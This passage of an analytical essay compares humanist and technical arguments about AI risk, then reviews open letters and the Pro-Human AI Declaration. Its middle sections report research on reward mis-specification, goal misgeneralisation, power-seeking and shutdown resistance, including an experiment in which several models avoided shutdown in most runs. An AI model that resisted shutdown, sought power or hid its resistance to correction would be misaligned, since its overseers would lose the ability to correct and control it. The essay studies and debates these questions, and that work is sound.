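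The Church and Harari also differ on where a person's dignity and rights come from. An earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), holds that human dignity does not depend on ability, so a machine that outperforms people does not reduce their worth. It also says that passing AI off as a person for fraudulent purposes is a grave wrong that could erode social trust, a position very close to Dennett's. But Harari regards human rights as cultural artefacts that people created by telling stories and writing laws. If he is right, whoever takes control of the stories could take away the rights. In Catholic teaching, dignity comes from God, so a machine could lead people to violate it but could not abolish it. People who agree on banning impersonation may therefore disagree about what is at stake.

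### How easily people are led

Most of these writers assume that people are easy to influence. The economist Pierre Lemieux, who discussed Harari's essay on Econlib in May 2023, took that danger seriously and described a race between building persuasive machines and educating people well enough to resist them. One of his readers, who signed as MarkW, did not take it seriously, pointing out that political content had never been scarce because millions of people produce it for free every day. He wrote that attention is scarce, and he doubted that a hundred million bots would find anywhere to post where people would read them.

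Another reader, Dylan, answered with the example of "wrong number" text scams. A swindler sends a message as if by mistake, chats for weeks or months with whoever replies, and asks for money once the victim trusts him. This takes a lot of labour, and a chatbot that remembered every conversation could do it far more cheaply. MarkW asked how a bot would get to talk to him, since he doesn't answer unknown numbers. Dylan said he had once been half persuaded by Tony Blair's case for invading Iraq, and MarkW replied that a bot has none of Blair's fame or power.

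MarkW has the stronger argument about strangers, and the persuasion experiments described earlier are consistent with it, since hidden arguments moved opinions very little when people had to come across them in ordinary use. But his objection is weaker against an assistant that people choose to consult every day, because it already has their attention. Harari's essay describes people who stop searching the web and reading newspapers because they can ask a single all-knowing oracle. Whether the oracle's owner would use it to push a view, and whether users would notice, are questions about companies as much as about gullibility.

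Lemieux himself objected to the remedy. He thought a state that controlled AI would be more likely to turn it on disobedient citizens than to protect them, and that AI would be safer if many people and organisations shared it. Harari had argued that unregulated AI creates social chaos, which helps autocrats and ruins democracies. Both writers are guessing about which kind of concentration or disorder is worse, and neither offers much evidence.

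### Machines and their owners

Dialektika's *The Philosophical Misdiagnosis of AI by Yuval Noah Harari* objects instead that Harari confuses the tool with the people who use it. A sentence such as "AI has hacked the operating system of our civilisation" has a machine as its subject, although companies built it and people type the prompts. On this view, Harari overrates what the systems can do, underrates human judgement, and distracts readers from the decisions of those in charge. The question of responsibility is still relevant, but the article's evidence is dated because it relies on a version of ChatGPT that acted only when prompted, and developers now build systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, observed that neither Dennett's philosophy nor Harari's was known for leading readers to a left-wing critique of economic power,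 which made Dennett's attack on the leading AI companies notable.

In 2026 Harari often talked about the companies that own AI. Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview in a Slovenian weekly, presents him as explaining why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. Abe's *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia les* (2026) quotes him in its headline as saying that compassion, empathy and democracy are irrelevant to the big technology companies. He still talks to these companies, and *On the Eve of Abundance* (November 2026) presents his conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work. It appeared in The Humanist Review, a magazine that Microsoft publishes.

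Harari can also answer the complaint without changing his theory. Calling AI an agent need not excuse anyone if "agent" means only something whose choices nobody specified in advance. Employees make their own decisions, for example, and their employers are still liable for many of them. The problem is that Harari goes further and describes AI as an alien species that arrives and takes power. That image leaves out the shareholders behind AI, and a reader who takes it seriously will look for a defence against the machine before asking who is paying for it.

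In *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review for the magazine Philosophy Now, Robinson raises a related doubt, describing what AI does as a simulation of thought. That may be true, but it only slightly weakens the argument about trust, because Harari himself wrote that AI showed no sign of consciousness or feelings, and that fake intimacy needs feelings only on the human side.

### What would count against it

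Harari's claim is hard to disprove. If a careful survey found that most people recognised machine-written propaganda and ignored it, someone who believed in the curtain of illusions could reply that the researchers were deceived too. Harari borrows the demon from Descartes, who used it because no observation could rule it out. That makes it useful for examining what anyone can know, but it does not help a legislator decide what to do.

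Other parts of the case are too vague to test as written. Harari and colleagues wrote that by 2028 the US presidential race "might no longer be run by humans". No result could disprove that sentence, because it says only "might", and they didn't define what running a race involves. A testable version would be that AI systems choose a major campaign's message, budget and targets, and that its staff hardly ever overrule them. Researchers could test the claim about institutions by counting how often officials reject an AI system's advice and checking whether they could still do the job without it. If officials went on rejecting bad advice as the systems spread, that would be evidence against Harari.

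He replies to people who want to wait for such evidence that waiting does serious harm. Speaking to the audience Taylor describes, he conceded that people had issued similar warnings about steam engines and aeroplanes and that things had turned out all right in the end. But he said "in the end" was not good enough, given how many people the failed experiments had killed. This is a fair reason to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't help anyone choose between warnings, because anyone who predicts a large enough disaster can say the same.

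### Harari's argument from intelligence

In 2024 Harari played down the technical scenario, telling Gardels that "the big robot rebellion is nowhere in sight" and that the AIs of the day were idiots outside one narrow field. Two years later his argument rested on general intelligence. In a public conversation in London on 5 October, recorded in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said history and evolution contain no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. Chickens don't control humans, he said, and the gap between people and AI will probably be at least as large. In an August interview, reported in InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), he thought it quite likely, on current trends, that AI would surpass people within ten years and take control as a result. He insisted that this was not inevitable,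 and complained that company heads who say it is are excusing themselves from responsibility.

His advice has changed accordingly. He signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, but in London he said he did not advocate stopping or pausing AI. He wants people to use existing systems in medicine and transport and to refuse the race to superintelligence, which he called ideological and almost religious.

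Much of this comes from the technical framing. The idea of a superintelligent machine comes from Good and Bostrom, and Russell had already used gorillas, whose survival depends on humans, to make the point that Harari makes with chickens. The New York Times essay had already borrowed from the technical framing. It opened with a survey in which half of the AI researchers questioned put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10 percent or more, before turning to language. The new element in 2026 is a general law that intelligence brings control.

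The rule that more intelligent beings control less intelligent ones has exceptions. Infants direct much of their parents' lives. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, makes infected rodents less afraid of cats, the animals in which it reproduces. Voters and company boards routinely give orders to people cleverer than they are. Harari might say that the gap in intelligence in these last two cases is too small to matter, but his own example of the lawyer is harder to reconcile with the rule, because the lawyer is just as intelligent on the savannah as in court and has power only in court. If power comes from a position inside a network, as *Nexus* maintains, then a very intelligent machine connected to nothing should be fairly weak, and anyone who expects it to take control would have to explain how it gets such a position.

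The chicken comparison also doesn't explain why an AI system would want to control anybody. People confine chickens because they want eggs and meat. For AI, technical researchers explain in detail how training produces goals and why almost any goal makes power useful. Harari knows at least part of this explanation, since *Nexus* retells Bostrom's story of the paperclip machine, but in the London conversation he argued from intelligence to control without discussing motive.

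The new argument also makes his old one partly redundant, because if greater intelligence is enough to take control, it hardly matters whether institutions consist of words. Harari tried to connect the two when he told the London audience that AI will take over everything made of words, and that each person must therefore ask what they are beyond words. But that is advice on how to live with a takeover of language, and it gives no reason to think that the danger begins with superintelligence. By his own account, the systems already in use are agents, and the AI bureaucrats he feared in 2024 were narrow systems. Governments could prevent anyone from building a superintelligence and still have those bureaucrats in their hospitals, schools and armies.

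## The technical argument about unintended goals

Harari's comparison with chickens left out the technical explanation of why a machine might seek control, which requires neither malice nor consciousness. The explanation starts with the fact that developers cannot write down everything they care about. Instead, they train a system to score well on something they can measure, and hope that the measure is close enough to what they want.

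Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled a person who cares about several features of the world but builds a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can eventually improve the features in its objective only by taking resources from the rest. They proved that if the robot settles into a final state, every feature missing from the objective has sunk to its lowest possible level. The robot lowers those features because they use resources it could put toward its objective, not out of hostility.

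One of their illustrations is a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of posts and the well-being of the community. The feed's value is the sum of its scores on these four things, and limits on attention and screen space cap the sum of their squares at 100. The best possible feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the designers measure only revenue and engagement, the software will eventually score about 7.1 on each of those and, if scores can't go below zero, 0 on the other two, for a total of about 14. The total rises before it falls, so anyone who checks on the feed early will conclude that it works.

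### A feed that maximises clicks

Suppose a company tells its ranking software to maximise clicks, and the software has 1,000 views to fill with two posts. Post A gets 10 clicks per 100 views and adds 2 units of reader benefit. Post B gets 14 clicks per 100 views and removes 1 unit.

| What the software shows | Clicks | Reader benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | +20 |
| A and B equally often | 120 | +5 |
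| B three times out of four | 130 | −2.5 |
| Always B | 140 | −10 |

The software responds only to clicks, so it ends up showing B every time. Readers lose 10 units, whereas they would have gained 5 if it had chosen at random. A half-trained version that picks B three times out of four does less harm because it is less effective at getting clicks.

The designers could reward benefit as well as clicks. If they count each unit of benefit as *w* clicks, A scores 10 + 2*w* per 100 views and B scores 14 − *w*, so A scores higher when *w* is more than 4/3. But they would then have to measure benefit, and they probably chose clicks because they couldn't measure it.

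A humanist would ask who chose clicks as the goal. If the company makes its money from advertising, it may have wanted clicks, in which case the software is misaligned with its readers but not with its owner. Better engineering won't fix that, because the engineers made no mistake. The humanist would also ask how the feed affects public debate, which the table leaves out. People could each benefit from the posts they read and still have few facts in common when they vote. Writers also notice which posts spread, so after a year there may be many more posts like B to rank and few like A.

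A technical researcher could treat public debate as another feature missing from the system's objective, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the well-being of the community. Somebody would then have to decide how many clicks to give up for a decent public debate, and the humanist would object to letting the company decide that alone.

### Goals that nobody rewarded

Even a perfect measure might not be enough. Training rewards what a system does, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training. Suppose the company finds a perfect measure of reader benefit, but the most helpful posts in its training data are also the longest. Software that learns to favour long posts will score as well in training as software that learns to favour helpful ones, but it will later favour a long conspiracy theory too.

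*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported the first demonstrations of this kind of failure. In one example, researchers trained a game-playing agent to open chests with keys. In new levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from a failure of ability, in which a system becomes incompetent in unfamiliar surroundings. The agent was still good at getting keys, and a system that keeps its skills can pursue a wrong goal much more effectively than one that loses them.

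The agent had come to value a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically how small an error in the reward function can cause this. Suppose the function gives slight credit for reaching a stepping stone. Reaching the real goal brings a large reward, but little reward follows for a long time. The agent may then do better by staying on the stepping stone forever and collecting the small reward over and over. Money and influence are stepping stones to many goals, so they are easy to reward by accident.

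### Why a system might resist correction

A system might also seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Bostrom argued in 2012 that intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, because these help with so many goals. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. For example, ranking software can't collect clicks while it is switched off, and it will collect fewer once engineers replace clicks with a better measure. Ordinary ranking software doesn't plan for either event, but a more capable system might.

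Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful but thinks that much less follows from this than Bostrom's readers suppose. Money would help Thorstad, a philosopher, achieve many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems will want power so much, and care so little about everything else, that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity to get it. Slight misalignment, such as valuing green tea a little too highly, would not be enough.

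Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power can't establish all this by itself, but his evidence that language models are safer than the theory suggests is less convincing. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. The answer shows that the model could recognise what is wrong with the plan. But technical researchers worry about systems that recognise this and still act differently, and interviewing a model is a poor way to test for that.

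In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If he is right, the theory is least informative about the systems that developers can safely study.

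Shutdown is the most important special case. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave its off switch alone, block it or press it. On certain assumptions, including that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the switch as such, it will block the switch if it expects a better outcome from continuing to run. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, who prefers to eat something disgusting on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent whose preferences depended on requests in this way could want to continue and still stop when told to. The theorem therefore shows developers what kind of preference to train, but not that training will produce it.

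The experimental results are mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Confusion about conflicting instructions probably explains much of the original result. But to prevent such confusion by giving clear instructions, a developer has to know beforehand which instructions will be unclear.

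The last step in the argument concerns capability. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied objectives that judge a system only by outcomes. They proved that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent that made random changes would struggle to get any accepted, so doing serious damage takes skill. They also proved that limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, though developers would need to know what that amount is.

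Both mathematical results concern fixed objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps updating the objective can keep benefiting, so correction is the obvious remedy. The technical worry is that a capable system would have a reason to prevent correction, might hide that it was doing so, and would be more likely to succeed as it became more capable.

### Systems without a single goal

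All this seems to assume that an AI system consistently pursues something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the assumption by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split each model's errors into bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way every time, and variance, the tendency to go wrong differently each time:

error = bias² + variance

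If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, three-quarters of the error comes from inconsistency. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, this share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, though the trend was noisy, less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

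RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this technical measure differs from the ordinary meaning of incoherence. A chess player who loses in a different way every time would score as highly incoherent despite always wanting to win. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. For example, questions that need more reasoning tend to be harder, so difficulty could explain the inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still less consistent, but a model may reason for longer because it is already lost. The models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are also well behind current models.

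A reader who commented on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an earlier essay on the same idea, made the more basic point that people are a hot mess too, but they build helicopters and roads, which hardly ever appear by accident. A system that is good at getting results is dangerous even if nobody can sum up its behaviour as a single goal.

The objection is strongest against the later steps of the argument. The ranking software in the table harms readers without having a unified mind, but a system would need to be much more consistent to acquire resources and resist shutdown over weeks. Developers have a strong reason to train the inconsistency away, though, because customers want agents that stay on task.

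### Aligned with whom?

A different objection is that technical researchers ask how to align AI but not whom to align it with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "human" to mean any designer, and Marklund and colleagues judge success by the designer's preferences. By that standard, a system that perfectly carried out a dictator's wishes would be aligned.

Technical researchers can reply that whoever society puts in charge will need a system that does what they ask, and that a superintelligence with a goal of its own would serve nobody. This is a good reason to work on control, but it does not justify leaving the politics until later, because a method for making AI obedient most benefits those who already own the AI.

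Critics also complain that the argument treats power and institutions as background. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has one person and one robot, and no competitors, shareholders, courts or trade unions. The simplification is deliberate, and if alignment fails for one person with no rivals, adding rivals will hardly make alignment easier. But the model leaves out most of the ways people correct powerful organisations, and it can't represent a disaster in which every machine obeys its owner.

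### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe such a disaster in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that the economy, culture and the state have served people partly because they depended on people to function. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI does all of this better and more cheaply, people will lose the influence they had because they were needed.

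In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their say in economic decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and this material may spread by exploiting their weaknesses. The state becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, and because it has little need of its citizens' labour, it has little reason to represent them. Each loss makes the others worse, since wealth shapes culture and politics, and culture shapes what people buy and vote for. Every step may be sensible for whoever takes it, but Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no central authority to consider the combined effect of these decisions.

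The reasoning resembles the click example, with institutions in place of software. Profit and economic growth have been tolerable measures of human welfare while production needed people, but a company that no longer needs people can maximise profit while they get poorer. The argument shares the humanist concern with culture and institutions and the technical concern with faulty measures. Kulveit's team concludes that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough. They believe that permanent disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to flourish, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent disempowerment.

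The evidence for the cultural part is thin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in the process because people form their values through it and then use those values to govern everything else. It also says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but cites only one work, from 2014. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, argues more cautiously that if people working with AI produce work expressing values they would not express alone, and this work outcompetes purely human work, the economy and culture could drift away from human values without anyone choosing it.

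*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining power over the rest. If so, the idea describes familiar dangers from a new angle. Whether this is right depends partly on what "aligned" means. If an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants, every system could be aligned and most people could still lose power, because the companies and governments that own them serve human interests less faithfully than they appear to. Critics answer that people with trustworthy AI advisers would ask where things were heading and refuse to go along. But a company that refused to automate might lose its customers to a competitor that did automate, and workers whom nobody needs have little bargaining power.

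### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, approached the same gap from research on social harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligence causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions interact and weaken society over time, until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

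Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has wrecked public debate, hackers can get into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Society could survive any one of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People who have learned to distrust every source can't agree on what to do, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

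This can happen without a superintelligence escaping control. The outcome is nearly the opposite of Kulveit's, in which institutions work very well but no longer for people. Kasirzadeh mainly wanted to unite existential-risk research with AI-ethics research. Some of the harms she includes, such as discriminatory profiling, come from AI ethics, while others, such as manipulation and the loss of trust, are humanist concerns.

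Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly disruption spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel quickly, but the world recovered from it, so it doesn't support the claim that a collapse would be permanent. Connection also allows undamaged places to help damaged ones.

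Her distinction has practical consequences. For decisive risks, she recommends central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to monitor their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Those bodies would have to recognise when the damage was approaching a dangerous threshold, but she leaves open how to set that threshold.

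Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that in both scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback in them only makes things worse. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He expects serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who have lost work or independence because of it. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely.

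The history supports Jedlička, but strikes work because employers need workers, and in Kulveit's scenario they eventually don't. Resistance would have to come before that point. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this reasoning to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. It compares the future state with oil-funded countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens are in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway is a more useful comparison, because it was a democracy before it found oil and its voters have kept control of the money.

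## Co-authorship and signatures as evidence of a split

If the people who make these arguments form separate groups, they should seldom write papers together. But they have often signed the same letters, so the evidence from co-authorship and the evidence from signatures seem to conflict.

Roytburg and Miller provide the most detailed co-authorship figures, reporting that 83.1 percent of co-author links are within AI safety or within AI ethics. Their study covers only conference papers in those two fields, so it leaves out historians and philosophers who publish books, such as Harari and Vallor.

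### How the co-authorship study works

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept every paper that matched at least one term from their lists of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "shutdown problem", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". Many of the matches were irrelevant. In a trial on 225 papers they labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41 percent for the safety terms and 56 percent for the ethics terms. They therefore used a language model to check each title and abstract and discard papers whose main topic was neither field, which left 6,442.

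Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the number of all terms it matched. Papers that scored 1 were pure safety, those that scored 0 were pure ethics, and the rest were mixed. Mixed papers made up 9.5 percent of the total. Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way across all their papers, then dropped everyone with a single paper. Of the 4,564 authors who remained, 51 percent were mixed.

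That is hard to reconcile with the study's description of the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field. Someone who has written only on safety can't have co-written a paper with someone who has written only on ethics, because the paper would have to be exclusively about each. Every link across the divide must therefore involve an author with a mixed record, so the study seems to have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other. The published percentages fit this reading. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5 percent were with another safety author, so for every 100 links between safety authors, about 36 cross the divide. For ethics authors the figure was 68.2 percent, which gives about 77 links within ethics. That makes 177 internal links out of 213, or 83.1 percent, which leaves no links for a third group. The 83.1 percent therefore describes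 collaborations between people who lean the same way, many of whom have worked on both subjects.

To test whether 83.1 percent is high, Roytburg and Miller compared it with two null models, which are artificial networks without the pattern they were looking for. In one, they kept the network and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors 1,000 times. With two groups of similar size, roughly half of the links would fall inside a group by chance. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but changed who was linked to whom. The real figure was significantly higher than both. But co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords count towards both of their scores, so they tend to get the same label even if they chose each other without regard to field. Neither null model preserves this effect, so part of the 83.1 percent comes from the labelling method.

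The claim about bridges is weaker. The abstract says that 5 percent of papers carry more than 85 percent of the bridging connections, but the results table ranks authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller found that 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. The figure was 86.4 percent when the labels were shuffled, so nearly all of this concentration would exist without any split. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1 percent fell from 58 percent to zero. They took this as a sign of fragility, but the share also fell to zero in both null models.

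The split in this literature is real but much smaller than the headline suggests. The better evidence for it is that only 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when labels were random. But pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be connected, at 15.0 percent.

The keyword lists also don't clearly separate ethics from the humanist framing. "Human dignity", "attention economy", "deepfakes" and "political polarization" are all ethics terms, so a conference paper on Harari's worries would count as ethics. The study also misses some of the technical framing because it excludes preprints, forum posts and books such as Bostrom's.

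### The letters of 2023 and 2025

Signing a letter takes far less effort than writing a paper, and it can bring together people who would never write a paper together. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, signed it that March. The news agency AAP carried a press release about his signature that lists Harari first and Stuart Russell second among the main co-signatories.

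The letter asks in a single paragraph whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. It cites Bostrom and Russell alongside a well-known AI-ethics paper that Gebru co-wrote. One of its proposals is watermarking, to tell real content from synthetic and to track leaked models. Dennett wanted watermarks for the first purpose, while a safety researcher might care only about the second, so both could support the measure without agreeing on its purpose.

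Dennett signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, as did the philosophers David Chalmers and Peter Singer, Harari's co-authors Harris and Raskin, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The one-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, without specifying how AI might cause extinction. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

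Dennett's essay of the same year had traced the danger to counterfeit people and the loss of trust. His signature shows that he took extinction seriously, but it isn't evidence that he expected machines to develop goals of their own. Some signatories may not even have meant to warn of extinction. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, later explained on his blog that when he signed, he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". The list's categories also match the two camps poorly. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, appears under "AI Scientists" and Yudkowsky under "Other Notable Figures".

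On 22 October 2025, a still broader group proposed a remedy, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Harari signed this statement too, and his 2026 London remarks are closer to it than to the pause letter.

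*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes signatories on their reasons. Russell cited the risk of human extinction and described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures. Harari thought superintelligence would break "the very operating system of human civilization". Walter Kim, an evangelical leader, wanted morally informed limits. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising, and said this was what the companies meant by superintelligence. The statement refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so Gordon-Levitt and Russell may have had different systems in mind.

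They would probably also disagree about when to lift the ban. If researchers worked out how to control a superintelligence, Russell's objection would largely disappear, but Gordon-Levitt's would remain, because a perfectly obedient machine can still imitate people and sell advertising. Since the ban also requires public support before it is lifted, someone who shares his view could keep opposing superintelligence after the scientists are satisfied. The signatories agree on a remedy for now, which is valuable to a legislator, but they support it for different reasons.

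### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles, so there is much more to compare. The Future of Life Institute convened its drafters, who worked on it in several in-person workshops. A wider meeting in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January then ratified it. By the Declaration's own count, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the endorsers Russell, Tristan Harris, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and teachers' and actors' unions.

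The table sorts the principles by the tradition each most resembles. A few could go in another row.

| Likely origin | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical framing | 7 | Off-switch; no superintelligence until it is safe; no systems that self-replicate or resist shutdown |
| Humanist framing | 10 | Label machine-made content; no false identity; no AI personhood; protect family and friendship |
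| Limits on concentrated power | 6 | No monopolies; no bailouts; democratic decisions about major changes |
| Liability, privacy and civil liberties | 10 | Developers liable for defects; rights over personal data; duties of care in medicine and law |

The superintelligence principle comes from the institute's 2025 statement and repeats both of its conditions almost word for word. The off-switch and the ban on resisting shutdown use terms from safety research, some of which are on Roytburg and Miller's list of safety terms. Dennett and Harari asked for bot labelling in 2023, though consumer protection would lead to the same rule. The limits on monopolies and bailouts come from an older suspicion of large companies and owe little to either framing. Bannon and Nader can share that suspicion without any theory of AI.

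The principle on legal personhood, the status of holding rights and duties in law, bars governments from granting personhood to AI systems and developers from designing systems that would deserve it. The second ban assumes that a machine could deserve personhood. Someone who believes that dignity comes from God may gladly sign on to the first ban but find the second meaningless. A philosopher who thinks machines might one day be conscious may consider the second more urgent.

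None of the 33 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) mentions bias or discrimination, the central subject of AI-ethics research. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, raised discriminatory outcomes in a supplementary statement, where it also wrote that work is essential to human dignity and that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable. It supported "the spirit" of the principles, and signatories to the published version had to agree only with that spirit. The preamble carries only the Future of Life Institute's name. Readers therefore cannot infer from Bannon's signature that he wants pre-development review of autonomous systems, or from Russell's that he thinks AI threatens faith communities.

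The institute's involvement is surprising because it began on the technical side. The preamble opens with machines replacing people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", and humanist principles outnumber technical ones. The institute may have come to believe that these harms matter in themselves, or it may have learned that humanist language wins allies. It was running an advertising campaign on the same theme at the time, which fits either explanation.

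### The assembly and the coalition in Washington

On 15 September 2026 the institute held an all-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), its purpose was to persuade Congress to act faster on AI. Sanders and Bannon both called for stronger oversight, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*.

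On the same day, Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced a second organisation, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, made up of groups from technology, policy, research and philanthropy. The coalition lists Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, as one of five co-founders, and its steering committee includes the institute and Mila, the Montreal research centre where Bengio works. Its members range from AI Safety Asia to the AI Psychological Research Coalition. Its main complaint, which fits either framing, is that a handful of corporations decide how AI works and who owns people's data. It also plans to develop campaign messages "proven to move people from concern to action", so its members intend to design some of their shared language.

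Curi (2026, *Scoop*) interviewed some of the assembly's speakers the day before the event and found that they had come for different reasons. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic over fears about safety. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, praised an agreement with Microsoft that protects students' data. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from social media as well as AI.

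Garcia also rejected any deal in which Congress passed a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act in return for a bad AI law. Such a deal is a much harder test of an alliance than a list of principles, because legislators seldom pass 33 measures at once. The equivalent for Coxon would be a strict law on superintelligence that did nothing about companion chatbots. If safety researchers accepted that law and bereaved parents opposed it, the alliance would break up even though they could all still sign the Declaration.

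## What newspapers printed and how readers responded

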